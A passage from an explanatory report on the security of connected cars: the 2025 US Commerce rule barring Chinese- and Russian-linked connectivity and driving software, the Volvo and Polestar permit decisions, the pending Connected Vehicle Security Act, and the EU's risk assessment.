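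Even so, the standard requires permanent connections while other countries look for ways to cut them. Ruter can isolate a Yutong bus by removing its SIM card, but a car approved under the Chinese standard must be able to stay in contact. The standard covers China, and a maker could leave these functions out of cars for export, but using the same design everywhere would save money. Buyers abroad should therefore ask which remote functions remain and who can use them. Tesla's new Chinese models must offer the kind of remote access that officials elsewhere fear in Chinese cars, so China evidently objects less to the connection than to foreign control of it.

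### Chinese cars at military sites abroad

OSW's *Smartphones on wheels* also lists restrictions that resemble China's treatment of Tesla:

| Country | Measure, as of the report |
|---|---|
| Israel | Media reported that the military had barred Chinese cars from its bases and withdrawn those used by senior officers |
| Poland | The defence ministry confirmed that it was preparing to limit Chinese-made vehicles in protected military areas |
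| Britain | Some defence institutions had tightened the rules for electric vehicles near selected sites, and media reported that the defence ministry had warned staff against sensitive conversations in cars |

The British warning is the most practical of these measures for protecting conversations. It costs nothing, applies wherever the car is and also covers microphones in European or American cars, but staff have to remember it.

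The Czech cybersecurity agency has issued a broader warning about products that send data to China or can be administered from there. It lists connected vehicles as one example and rates these threats as high.

The public evidence behind such measures is thin. British media reported in 2023 that officials had found a suspected Chinese tracking device in a government vehicle. Lion Cage, a Norwegian project led by the engineer Tor Indstøy and separate from Ruter's bus test of the same name, examined a Chinese-made electric car and found that about 90% of its outgoing communications went to China. They ranged from simple voice commands to location data. A maker with its servers in China would receive such data in normal operation, and the percentage does not show what anyone did with the data.

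Uznańska recommends that Europe adopt its own security certification and use China's rules as a precedent, which would make it awkward for Beijing to object. The EU's proposal for reciprocal data localisation is based on similar reasoning.

### What a site ban can and cannot prevent

Banning foreign cars from sensitive sites is inexpensive and works from the first day. Guards can recognise a brand without knowing about its software, and a car outside the fence cannot film inside a hangar or record people talking beside it. The ban works whether the maker is hostile or merely careless with its servers, so it is a sensible precaution while governments are still learning what data the cars send.

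It protects only a small area, however. Cars on a public road can still film the gate and everyone who uses it. Beidaihe solved this by closing a whole district to Teslas, which is practical for two months in a seaside resort but not for every road past a barracks. A ban by brand also misses phones and other makes of car with foreign cameras or communication modules.

Location data are even harder to contain, because they reveal almost as much when a car is parked near a base as when it is parked inside. If an officer leaves a banned car 300 metres from the base at 7:30 every weekday morning and collects it at four, the car's position log shows where the officer probably works, as well as where they sleep and which school their children attend.

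China's standards bodies have proposed an alternative that does not depend on the brand. A single control would switch off a car's outward-facing cameras, radar and other sensors, and an exterior light would show guards that they were off. A driver could then take the car into a sensitive site. But the maker's software would normally operate both the sensors and the light, so a dishonest maker could show the light and keep recording. A physical cover over each lens, or a switch that cuts power to the sensors, would be harder to fake, but the car could still report its position.

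None of these measures prevents a remote shutdown. A maker that could disable its cars could do so while they were parked at officers' homes on the morning of a mobilisation, regardless of any ban at the base. Israel's reported withdrawal of Chinese cars from senior officers addresses this risk by removing the cars altogether. A government can withdraw cars from its own fleet, but most soldiers, doctors and power-station engineers drive to work in cars they bought themselves.

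## The US connected-vehicle rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that will gradually bar Chinese and Russian technology from two parts of new passenger cars, the equipment that connects them to outside networks and the software that drives them without human supervision. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the rule's full text, appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 16 January and took effect on 17 March. Whether the rule bars a technology depends on who made it and where, and nobody has to inspect a car to apply it.

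### Emergency powers

The rule's legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest if the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. Executive Order 13873 declared such an emergency in May 2019 over communications technology from foreign adversaries, and gave the Commerce Secretary the power to block transactions involving it. Presidents had renewed the emergency every year up to the time of the rule.

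Under the order, the Secretary must find that the technology comes from someone with a specified link to a foreign adversary and that it poses an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic damage to infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security. The order allows bans on whole classes of transactions, so the department did not have to find a fault in any particular car. The rule applies only to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Russia, although the department's list of foreign adversaries also included Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

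The law behind the rule affected its wording. Selling a US-built car to a US dealer is a domestic transaction, so the rule covers the car's software only if a foreign party still has an interest in that software, such as a licence, a share of the profits or a duty to maintain the code. The law also bars the president from restricting imports of "information or informational materials", which include films and compact discs. The bureau interprets this exception as protecting expression, not software that controls a vehicle, but one commenter warned that the issue could lead to lawsuits. If a court strikes down one part of the rule, the bureau intends the rest to stay in force.

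### The government's evidence

The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that China and Russia can make companies share their access to vehicles. It cites Chinese laws on intelligence, counter-espionage, national security and terrorism, and Russian laws under which the FSB, the domestic security service, can sometimes make companies install its equipment.

A less familiar but more specific Chinese regulation, from 2021, requires companies, including makers of automotive systems, to report vulnerabilities to the authorities before repairing them. The bureau says this gives the Chinese government a collection of flaws that may still be unrepaired. The regulation is useful evidence of a risk that does not depend on anyone planting a hidden function. Britain's inspectors had found that an attacker could exploit Huawei's careless mistakes, and the regulation gives the Chinese state an official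 way to learn of such mistakes early.

The bureau cites past conduct by China and Russia. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into the networks of US infrastructure and prepared for later attacks. Russian intelligence put malware into an update from the software company SolarWinds, affecting more than 18,000 users, including nine US government agencies. The SolarWinds attack shows that a trusted supplier's update can carry hostile code to thousands of customers at once. But a ban on Chinese and Russian suppliers would not have stopped either attack, because SolarWinds is an American company and Volt Typhoon broke in from outside.

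There is less evidence from cars. Researchers took over one carmaker's connectivity system by disturbing its processor's voltage, and gained access to acceleration and private data. A Chinese carmaker with US operations says in its privacy policy that it stores personal data in the United States "in principle", but may transfer it to its headquarters in China. The bureau also describes worse possibilities, such as an update that makes a car open its doors while moving, or many disabled cars blocking major roads, but it cites no case in which a Chinese or Russian supplier has done anything like this.

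One commenter called the threats hypothetical and said that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason not to provoke a conflict. The bureau conceded that many of the risks were "forward-looking" but said it wanted to act before anyone could exploit them. It added that a government might decide that the strategic benefit of an attack was worth the harm. That is more plausible during or just before a war than at other times.

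The case against Russia is weaker, since the bureau acknowledges that Russia has been less active in the world car market. But the bureau argues that Russia is rebuilding its car industry, partly through a state corporation founded in 2024, and could become a supplier later.

### From six systems to two

In March 2024 the bureau asked the public about six systems that it might regulate. The final rule treats them as follows:

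| System considered | Treatment in the final rule |
|---|---|
| Telematics, which exchanges vehicle data with outside networks | Covered as connectivity |
| Satellite and mobile communication | Covered as connectivity |
| Automated driving | Software covered, hardware left out |
| Vehicle operating system | Covered only where it runs connectivity or automated driving |
| Driver assistance | Left out |
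| Battery management | Left out |

Companies had asked for a narrower rule, and the bureau agreed that covering all six would go too far. Its analysis suggested that an attacker would mainly reach a car's data and controls through telematics. Because "telematics" usually refers to mobile networks, the bureau chose the broader term "vehicle connectivity system", which also includes Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

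The definition covers hardware or software that directly enables radio communication above 450 megahertz. Mobile networks, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use higher frequencies, while many key fobs and tyre-pressure sensors use lower ones. The bureau excluded cameras, radar and LiDAR, digital keys that use ultrawideband radio, and equipment that only receives signals, such as satellite navigation and FM radio. A phone paired with a car is not covered, but a device added later to connect the car may be.

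The rule defines an automated driving system as one that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis (SAE levels 3 to 5). The bureau notes that the neural networks in such software are opaque even to the carmakers that buy it. Because the rule excludes certain suppliers, inspectors do not have to understand the networks.

### The four prohibitions and their dates

All four prohibitions depend on whether China or Russia owns or controls a company, has legal authority over it or can tell it what to do. Such a company is called "linked" below.

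| Prohibited act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Importing connectivity hardware that a linked company designed, developed, made or supplied | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |
| Importing a car with connectivity or automated driving software from a linked company | Model year 2027 |
| Selling such a car in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Selling any car with connectivity equipment or automated driving software, if the carmaker itself is linked | Model year 2027 |

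Carmakers usually start selling a model year during the previous calendar year, so the software bans already affect new cars in December 2026.

The fourth prohibition, the broadest, applies even if a linked company builds the car in the United States and buys all the covered hardware and software from American suppliers. The bureau reasons that a carmaker sets the specifications for these systems and has direct access to them before the sale, with little outside supervision. Linked carmakers also may not run robotaxi services using cars with automated driving software.

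A company breaks the rule only if it acts knowingly, which includes ignoring facts that make a violation highly probable. Dealers that only sell finished cars have no duties under it. When the bureau published the rule, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 per violation, and the maximum criminal fine was $1 million.

### Which companies count as linked

A company is linked if its headquarters, legal seat or main place of business is in China or Russia. It is also linked if people or companies from those countries can decide important matters for it through shares, board seats, contracts or informal arrangements. Some commenters asked for a fixed ownership threshold, such as 25% or 50%, which other US departments use or had proposed. The bureau refused because a company could reduce its Chinese shareholding on paper without changing who controlled it.

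The Bureau of Industry and Security gives dozens of examples, and in some of them it defines a link broadly. In one, a company has eight directors, three of them Chinese citizens, and major decisions need a 75% majority. The other five directors have only 62.5% of the votes, so the three can block any major decision and the company is linked. In another, a 1% special share is enough because it gives a government veto rights. A third company is linked because one independent member of its supervisory committee has ties to the Chinese government and used to be a director of a Chinese state enterprise. A carmaker could easily miss a connection like that when checking a distant supplier.

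Location matters as well as ownership. An American carmaker's software office in Shanghai is linked because it is subject to Chinese law, even though its parent company is not linked. An engineer's citizenship alone does not bring software under the ban, so Chinese citizens can write driving software in Munich for a German-owned company.

### Older code, firmware and open source

The software bans cover applications, operating systems and middleware, which connects the two. They set no minimum share of linked code, so if a linked company wrote one module of an automated driving system, the whole system counts as linked. Some commenters wanted the bureau to allow a small proportion of such code, but it replied that suppliers could then get below the limit by adding more code from elsewhere.

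The software bans would have been very difficult to apply to old programs because carmakers often cannot tell who wrote each part. The rule therefore exempts software components from before 17 March 2026, provided no linked company maintains or changes them after that date. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls this date a major compliance milestone. The bans do not cover model year 2026 cars, whatever software they contain. A model year 2027 car may contain older Chinese code if somebody else now maintains it. Carmakers had a year to buy the rights to such code and move the work to their own engineers.

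Under the exemption, a hidden function from 2025 could legally remain in a car sold in 2030. The bureau expects carmakers to find and repair flaws in old software as they keep developing and testing it, which seems optimistic given Britain's experience with Huawei. However, the exemption removes the supplier's power to change the code later, which is the risk that is hardest to address through inspection.

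Firmware, the basic software that directly controls a hardware device, is also exempt. The bureau acknowledged that firmware carries similar risks, but said suppliers usually ship it with the hardware, so banning it would effectively ban the hardware. Until model year 2030, a new American car can therefore contain a Chinese modem running Chinese firmware.

Open-source software is exempt even if some contributors are Chinese, because anyone can read the source code. The exemption ends if a company modifies the software for its own product and does not share the result. A neural network that its maker calls open source qualifies only if the maker releases the source code and training data in full. This requirement is sensible because nobody can check a file of weights by reading it.

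### A car from Ohio with software from Munich

Suppose an American-owned carmaker builds a model year 2027 car in Ohio. It licenses the driving software from a Munich company owned by a private company headquartered in Shanghai. The Munich company wrote all the code in Germany and will supply updates.

If the software provides only level 2 assistance, it falls outside the definition of automated driving, so the carmaker may use it. At level 3, the definition covers it, because it can perform the whole driving task for a time. The foreign interest is also clear, because the Munich company keeps its rights in the software and must keep updating it.

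The supplier is legally German, but it counts as linked to China because its parent controls it and is subject to Chinese jurisdiction. The bureau reaches the same result in its example of a US subsidiary of a private Chinese company. The engineers' location and citizenship make no difference.

A claim that the Munich company finished the code in 2025 would help the carmaker only if the Munich company stopped working on it before the March 2026 cut-off and an unlinked company took over the maintenance. Driving software that needs frequent improvements from its original developers can hardly meet that condition.

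The carmaker would therefore break the rule by selling the car to a dealer, even though it built the car in Ohio and the software might be excellent. It could replace the software or apply for permission to use it. Buying the code outright might also work, and the bureau says it is willing to consider such plans.

If the Shanghai company owned the carmaker instead, the fourth prohibition would stop the carmaker from selling the car even with American driving software.

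### Declarations without component lists

A carmaker that imports or sells cars with covered software in which a foreigner has an interest must send the bureau a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. Importers of connectivity hardware have a similar duty. The declarant certifies that no linked company designed, developed, made or supplied the covered technology, and that it has investigated its supply chain. The requirement applies even if the supplier is German or Japanese, because the bureau wants carmakers to check who supplies their suppliers. If nothing relevant has changed, the carmaker can confirm an earlier declaration instead of filing a new one.

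The draft rule of September 2024 would also have required companies to submit lists of their hardware and software components, known as bills of materials, and of the outside servers that the connectivity hardware contacts. Companies objected that the component lists contained trade secrets, that hackers might steal them from the government, and that third parties such as app providers determined which servers a car contacted. The final rule drops both requirements. Companies must instead keep the records behind their declarations for ten years and hand them over on request.

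The worry about theft was reasonable after the earlier break-in at the US government's personnel office. But without the lists on file, the bureau can't search every carmaker's products as soon as a component comes under suspicion, and has to ask the companies one by one. The list of servers would have been particularly useful because outsiders could have checked it by measuring a car's traffic, as Alias Robotics did with the G1. A signed declaration doesn't establish that its contents are true if nobody verifies them.

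False declarations can lead to prosecution, so companies have a strong reason to investigate. But they may rely on statements from suppliers, and the bureau concedes that carmakers know little about the lower levels of their supply chains. The bureau rejected a system based only on record-keeping, arguing that prohibited parts would then be discovered after the cars had been sold, and that recalls rarely reach every car.

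### Permission to make an exception

A general authorisation allows a class of low-risk transactions without an application, but linked companies cannot use one. DLA Piper described two in April 2026. One covers cases such as cars used for display, for off-road testing, or on public roads for fewer than 30 days a year. The other covers temporary imports for export to another country. The bureau had also planned an exception for companies that make fewer than 1,000 vehicles a year, but the firm's summary does not mention one.

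Any other company that wants to make a prohibited sale needs a specific authorisation, which the bureau grants case by case. The bureau aims to decide within 90 days, and an authorisation normally lasts at least one model year. The applicant must explain how it would limit Chinese or Russian access to the technology. The bureau may demand software checks, controls on access to buildings and computer systems, or outside audits. It may also require a carmaker linked to China or Russia to install all the covered hardware and software in the United States.

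Carmakers with Chinese owners, such as Volvo and Polestar, need this kind of permit to sell new models, so for them the rule is closer to a licensing system than a ban.

### What the rule leaves out

An American carmaker can still buy level 2 driver assistance from a Chinese company. The connectivity rules give some protection because the Chinese company cannot supply its own software for the car's mobile connection. Updates would normally pass through the carmaker, which could test them first. But level 2 software can apply the brakes, and a hidden function set to activate on a certain date would not need a connection.

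The bureau left out battery management systems because they usually have no wireless link of their own. If a battery system contains a mobile module, the module counts as connectivity hardware. The Oslo test partly supports this approach, because Yutong reached the power supply through the bus's mobile connection. Controlling the connection blocks that route but does not help if the carmaker unknowingly distributes harmful battery software in its own updates.

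The rule also deliberately leaves out LiDAR. Several commenters wanted it included, and one cited research suggesting that Chinese manufacturers could build vulnerabilities into their sensors. The bureau agreed that LiDAR might pose a risk, but considered the driving software more important because it receives all the sensor data and controls the car.

The rule allows cars already on the road to stay in use. The bureau refused to exempt old hardware designs because their flaws could endanger the country for decades. The Chinese modems that carmakers may install until model year 2030 could pose the same lasting risk, and the rule allows importers to keep bringing in replacement parts for those cars.

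Software updates sent after a car is sold are a less obvious gap. The software bans apply when a company imports or sells a car, and a later update is normally neither an import nor a sale. The bureau also says that software updates alone do not require a revised declaration. A carmaker could apparently start using a linked supplier for updates to cars it has already sold. The gap may be small in practice, because the carmaker would probably want to use the same code in next year's model, which needs its own declaration.

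Trucks and buses are the largest omission. The rule covers only vehicles whose maximum permitted weight, including load, is 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms) or less. The draft had included heavier ones, but the Bureau of Industry and Security removed them because their supply chains are more complicated, while stressing that the danger was no smaller. In its announcement of the rule, *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025), the bureau promised separate regulations for trucks and buses "in the near future". The 2025 rule would not block the sale of the bus that Ruter tested. It also leaves out pavement delivery robots and farm machines, such as those disabled after the theft in Ukraine.

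### Costs, protectionism and untested products

The bureau raised its estimate of the initial cost of compliance after companies complained that it was too low:

| Cost per company | Draft rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | $30,964 to $38,554 | $56,671 to $77,055 |
| Each later year | $16,133 to $80,667 | $24,200 to $48,400 |

These sums cover studying the rule, investigating suppliers and preparing declarations. They are small for a carmaker, but they do not include replacing a modem or rewriting driving software, which could cost far more. Companies said they redesign a vehicle's technology only every four to six years, so the deadlines could fall midway through a model's life. Some asked for up to six more years for hardware. The bureau kept its dates but said it might grant temporary permits to companies moving towards compliance.

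One commenter accused the Bureau of Industry and Security of "politicization" and asked it to drop every prohibition against China. The bureau declined, citing national security. Others complained that it had ignored existing trade measures. It replied that other agencies had reviewed the rule and that the security risks existed regardless of trade policy. Yet the bureau's own account of the threat includes Chinese subsidies, growing production and new factories in other countries. In the bureau's announcement, White House economic adviser Lael Brainard said that China was trying to "dominate the future of the auto industry".

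The rule's limits are evidence against pure protectionism, since a government that mainly wanted to help American suppliers would probably have banned Chinese LiDAR and driver assistance too. The fourth prohibition does suggest protectionism, because it benefits American carmakers by keeping Chinese carmakers out even when they buy all the covered technology from American companies. But someone worried about security could also want that prohibition, so we can't tell from the rule's text which motive mattered more.

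Other commenters objected that the rule judges suppliers without testing their products. They proposed accepting cars that met international standards, such as the UN regulations on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates. One argued that the rule should consider where a company designs its software, not who owns the company. The bureau answered that the Chinese government could force a Chinese owner to provide access wherever the engineers worked, and that the standards were not written to deal with a hostile state. It also refused to exempt companies based in allied countries, because they might have Chinese owners or suppliers.

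The bureau's answer is convincing for future updates, which inspectors cannot test in advance, but less so for ordinary vulnerabilities. The rule allows a carelessly written American system, which Chinese hackers could attack as Russian intelligence attacked SolarWinds. Product testing would reduce that risk whatever the supplier's nationality.

Under the rule, testing matters mainly for companies that request a specific authorisation. The bureau then considers security standards and may require outside verification. It does not publish the authorisations it approves, so other companies and the public cannot see how much evidence was enough.

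## Volvo, Polestar and Ford under the US rule

The Chinese group Geely owns a majority of two Swedish car brands, Volvo and Polestar. Under the 2025 rule, neither could sell new models in the United States without a specific authorisation from the Commerce Department, and both applied. The department authorised Volvo in May 2026 and refused Polestar a month later. It did not publicly explain why it treated them differently. According to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), the department does not publish applications or decisions, so outsiders depend on what the companies disclose.

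### Volvo's authorisation

Volvo Cars (2026) announced its authorisation on 26 May, in a notice required by EU market-abuse rules. The decision followed talks with US officials about the company's governance, technology and data security. In the notice, Volvo did not list any conditions or describe what it had offered. It gave more detail about its place in the American economy, citing more than $1.3 billion invested in a factory in Charleston, South Carolina, over 2,000 jobs created, and 281 dealers that employ about 11,500 people.

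Mannes and Shepardson report in *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* that Volvo confirmed it had needed the permit because of its ownership and said its cars must still meet the rule's specifications. The permit therefore seems to exempt Volvo from the ban on carmakers with Chinese owners but not from the ban on Chinese software. If so, Volvo still cannot use driving software that Geely's engineers write in China.

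Transport Topics' *Volvo Wins U.S. Clearance Over China-Tied Vehicle Ban* reports that Volvo has not announced any of the audits or access limits the department can require, and that neither the White House nor the department immediately answered press questions.

### Polestar's refusal

Polestar announced on 25 June that the department had refused its application and that it would not appeal. It had warned in 2024 that the rule would "effectively prohibit" it from selling cars in the United States, including cars made there. It can still sell its existing Polestar 3 and Polestar 4 vehicles and will keep its service network open. Polestar can bear the loss because the United States accounted for only 6% of its sales in the first quarter of 2026, while Europe accounted for 78%. It reported the refusal to US investors in its half-year results on 3 September, according to DIGITIMES's *BIS blocks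 Polestar authorization, forcing new vehicles out of US market* (2026).

Popa (2026) notes in *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US* that the Polestar 3 is built at Volvo's South Carolina factory. In March, Volvo said it would concentrate production there and stop building the model in Chengdu, China. After the refusal, Volvo said it was too early to tell whether that plan would change. The refusal may therefore keep some production in China that was due to move to the United States.

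The US rule covers carmakers under Chinese control wherever they build their cars, so such a company would normally be refused. Volvo's permit therefore needs more explanation than Polestar's refusal, even though Electrek's *Polestar barred from US over the Chinese connected vehicle rule* called the refusal "a dangerous precedent".

Internet Info Agency's *Polestar's U.S. Waiver Request Denied, While Geely-owned Volvo Gets Approval* (2026) gives the most detailed account of Polestar's application. Polestar reportedly offered stricter cybersecurity reviews, changes to where it stored data, and safeguards to keep companies with Chinese ties from managing vehicle data. Officials then told Polestar's lawyers that they had enough information and were preparing to recommend approval. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, reportedly said that if Volvo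 received a permit, Polestar could reasonably expect one too.

This account needs caution because it is a short, unsigned article that cites no source and dates both decisions a year too early. If it is accurate, something changed between the officials' recommendation and the final decision, but nobody has said publicly what.

### What could explain the difference

Differences between the cars are unlikely to explain why Volvo and Polestar were treated differently. According to Internet Info Agency, the Polestar 3 shares its software architecture and most of its hardware with Volvo's EX90, and both are built on the same assembly line. The two cars probably also have similar connections and receive updates by similar routes. The companies could still differ in who runs the servers, who holds the signing keys and who can give orders to management.

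One possible security reason is Polestar's financial dependence on its owner. Polestar has struggled to make a profit and has repeatedly needed capital from Geely and Geely's chairman, Li Shufu. A company that relies on its owner for money will find it hard to refuse the owner's instructions, whatever it has promised about data storage. Another possible reason is economic, because refusing Volvo would have threatened far more American jobs. Both explanations fit the facts, but no public evidence shows that either one influenced the department.

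The refusal does little about the Polestars already on American roads. If officials thought the company's access to its cars was dangerous, the same concern applies to those cars.

### Ford's Lincoln Nautilus

Ford's application concerns almost the opposite case. Ford is American and develops the software for its Lincoln Nautilus in the United States, but a factory in China builds the car and installs the software. Ford told Reuters that it therefore needed permission to keep importing the model. The installation probably matters because the rule covers suppliers under Chinese jurisdiction as well as those with Chinese owners.

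Someone in the factory could install altered software. Ford could reduce this risk by comparing the software in arriving cars with the version its American engineers released. This would be much easier than the comparison Britain's inspectors attempted with Huawei's equipment, because Ford has both the source code and the finished program. The comparison would not reveal changes to the car's electronic parts.

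Ford expected to begin importing the 2027 model in January. The outcome of its application was still not public on 1 December 2026, when *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) reported that the company had requested authorisation. In August, Carscoops' *Ford Will Stop Importing Lincoln’s Best-Seller From China* (2026) reported that Ford would end the imports, but not yet. A temporary permit, which the bureau has said it might grant, would suit that plan.

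Other companies have changed their plans too. AsiaOne reported that General Motors will move production of its Chinese-built Buick Envision to Kansas from 2028, and has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027. General Motors would not say whether it had applied for a permit. The Italian tyre maker Pirelli warned that the rule might bar one of its products because it has a large Chinese shareholder. Italy's government responded by limiting how many directors that shareholder could appoint, which reduces its control without requiring it to sell any shares.

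### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties want to write the restrictions into law and extend them. Senators Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, sponsor the Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026. Its main supporters in the House are John Moolenaar, chairman of the China committee, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat. The bill would add Iran and North Korea to the two countries the rule already covers.

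Its most disputed provision limits ownership. The House bill as introduced, summarised in CongressDocket's *Prohibition on connected vehicles and other transactions*, would bar vehicles from any manufacturer in which entities from a covered country hold more than 15% of the shares, votes, board seats "or other indicia of control". Separate Chinese holdings count together towards the limit, according to Li (2026) in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*.

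Suppose a Chinese shareholder appoints one of a carmaker's eight directors. It then has 12.5% of the board, and the carmaker is within the limit. If it appoints two, it has 25% and the carmaker is banned, even if the other six directors can outvote those two on everything. Under the 2025 rule, the test is instead whether the shareholder can decide important matters.

On 22 July the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote with two amendments, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that the bill would need substantial revision to become law. Li reports that senators disagreed over whether it would cover European carmakers and raise costs for American electric-car makers.

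Mercedes-Benz was the obvious example, because Chinese investors hold nearly 20% of it. *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections* (Cappelletti and Tang, 2026) describes them as passive investors. In September the Republican senator Rand Paul held up the bill over Mercedes when nearly every other senator was ready to support it. Moreno agreed that the president would not sign a law banning Mercedes. He said the sponsors had to find a solution, and he also mentioned Volvo.

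The four sponsors announced a deal at the beginning of December. St-Pierre (2026), in *Un accord bipartisan permet à la Chambre de voter*, reports that the ownership limit would now start at 20% and fall to 15% in 2030. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) describes the other main terms of the House text:

| | The 2025 rule | The House bill in December 2026 |
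|---|---|---|
| Countries | China and Russia | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Ownership | No fixed limit; depends on control | 20%, falling to 15% in 2030 |
| Electric-car batteries | Covered only if they contain connectivity hardware | Covers certain electronic systems built into them |
| Maximum civil penalty | $368,136 (when issued) or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, per violation | $1.5 million or five times the transaction's value, whichever is greater, for each day |
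| Duration | No expiry date | 15 years, with possible five-year extensions |

With nearly 20% Chinese ownership, Mercedes would be just below the first limit. From 2030 it would exceed the second unless Chinese investors sold some of their shares or lawmakers made an exception. Volvo is far above both, so it would need an exception immediately under a simple ownership limit.

Neither chamber had passed the bill by 4 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026). Stumpf explains in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the House may vote in the week of 7 December under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate and the president would then have to approve it. The White House did not answer when the Associated Press asked in September for the administration's position.

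### A fixed limit or case-by-case decisions

Supporters of a statute want to make the restrictions hard for a later administration to reverse, and they have some reason to worry about the current one. In January 2026 President Trump said of Chinese carmakers that wanted to build American factories, "Let China come in." His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ruled out joint ventures with them in April, but in September Trump again said he would not oppose such factories. A law would settle the question for companies that plan a factory or a new model years ahead. The restrictions would also no longer depend on a declared national emergency.

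A fixed limit would also have treated Volvo and Polestar alike, by excluding both. Companies would know the limit in advance and would gain nothing by lobbying an official. The large carmakers, which would benefit from the absence of Chinese competitors, favour the bill. In September a group representing General Motors, Ford, Toyota, Volkswagen and others urged Congress to pass a permanent ban before the end of the year, according to AsiaOne's *Automakers urge Congress to quickly pass law banning Chinese cars* (2026).

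The case for discretion is that a shareholding is a poor measure of control, as the bureau argued when it rejected a fixed ownership threshold in 2025. A passive investor with a 19% stake may have no access to a car's software. A carmaker that might get a permit also has a reason to improve its security, which it would not have if a fixed limit ruled it out.

Discretion is the better way to judge access, but officials kept their reasons for the Volvo and Polestar decisions secret, so another company with a Chinese shareholder cannot learn from them what it would have to change. The department could publish the main conditions of each permit without revealing trade secrets. Britain published its inspectors' findings on Huawei for years, in far more technical detail than this would need.

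The bill also has an openly economic purpose. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Moolenaar speaks of American manufacturing and Chinese trade practices before calling the cars "rolling data collection devices". The bill as introduced counted certain airbags and seatbelts as connectivity hardware, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime*, although an ordinary seatbelt cannot transmit anyone's location. A legislature can legitimately protect an industry from subsidised competitors, but that aim needs different evidence from a claim about spying. The Congressional Budget Office could not determine what the Senate version would cost companies.

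### Responses from Geely and China

Geely reacted mildly to the refusal and did not accuse the US government of anything, perhaps because Volvo still needs its permit. In a statement reported in Global Times' *US steps up crackdown on China EVs with Polestar ban* (2026), Geely said it knew of the decision and was confident in its companies' managers as they explored "all available avenues" to serve customers.

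The criticism in the state newspaper came from researchers, not a ministry. Zhou Mi of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation said such restrictions politicised industrial questions and could slow the spread of new technology in the United States. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, argued that excluding China from supply chains would delay the American electric-car industry. Chinese officials had been friendlier before the decision. In April the trade representative Li Chenggang told a Ford executive in Beijing that the two countries' car industries were highly complementary.

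These objections are mainly economic and may well be right about prices and choice, but they do not address the American concern that the Chinese government could order Geely to use its access to the cars.

### Chinese cars from Canada and Mexico

Mexico and Canada are more open to Chinese cars than the United States is. According to Stumpf, the cars are popular in Mexico, and sales are starting in Canada. InsideEVs, which published Stumpf's article, reported that Tesla had already used 90% of Canada's import quota for Chinese-built electric cars, so a large share of these imports comes from an American company's factory in Shanghai.

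The existing US rule covers companies that import or sell cars, and it appears not to apply to a Canadian family that drives its own Chinese car to Vermont for a holiday. That car's cameras could record the same streets as a car sold in Vermont, though there are far fewer visiting cars. Some lawmakers want to close this gap. In June, Carscoops' *Congresswomen Want To Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) reported on a proposal that would also cover cars not made or sold in the United States.

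The Connected Vehicle Security Act might do so as well. The Senate bill as introduced takes its definition of importation from a drug-control law, which counts bringing any article into the country as importation, whether or not customs law does. Read literally, the definition could cover the family's holiday trip. Border officers would then have to turn back private cars by brand, or identify every car whose maker has too many Chinese shareholders.

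A Senate defence bill would direct the Pentagon to ban connected vehicles from adversary countries on its property, according to *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill* (Peters, Fischer and Reinstein, 2026). Guards could apply such a ban to a car with Mexican number plates as easily as to one with US plates, much as Chinese guards turned away Teslas.

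## The European Union's risk assessment and its dispute over naming countries

The European Union has no equivalent of the US connected-vehicle rule. In February 2026 it published a joint risk assessment of connected and automated vehicles. The assessment found that the EU's approval rules do not adequately protect against a supplier acting under pressure from a hostile state. A law proposed a few weeks earlier would have let the European Commission name the countries that pose this risk. In late November, EU governments reportedly dropped that power from the proposal because they feared Chinese retaliation.

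### How experts scored 107 risks

The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) covers cars, vans, trucks and buses. The group consists of the member states, the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. National experts first listed the risks they considered most relevant, then rated the impact and likelihood of each. Delegates discussed the results in a workshop and drew up the conclusions. The assessment focuses on deliberate attacks rather than accidents.

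The experts identified 107 risks. Fourteen had a "critical" impact and a "medium" likelihood, the highest combination that any risk received, and the group treats these as the top risks:

| Area | Top risks |
|---|---|
| Driving software | An attacker deceives it, for example with altered road signs; a hostile state alters it during training; an attacker reaches it through another system |
| Vehicle controls | An attacker disrupts the moving vehicle by radio, makes the battery burn, or manipulates the control units |
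| Connectivity | An attacker uses it to reach other systems |
| Sensors | An attacker uses them to reach other systems, or reaches them from other systems |
| Charging | An attacker overcharges the battery until it overheats or explodes |
| Servers and updates | An attacker hides a backdoor in a widely used open-source library, or manipulates an over-the-air update |
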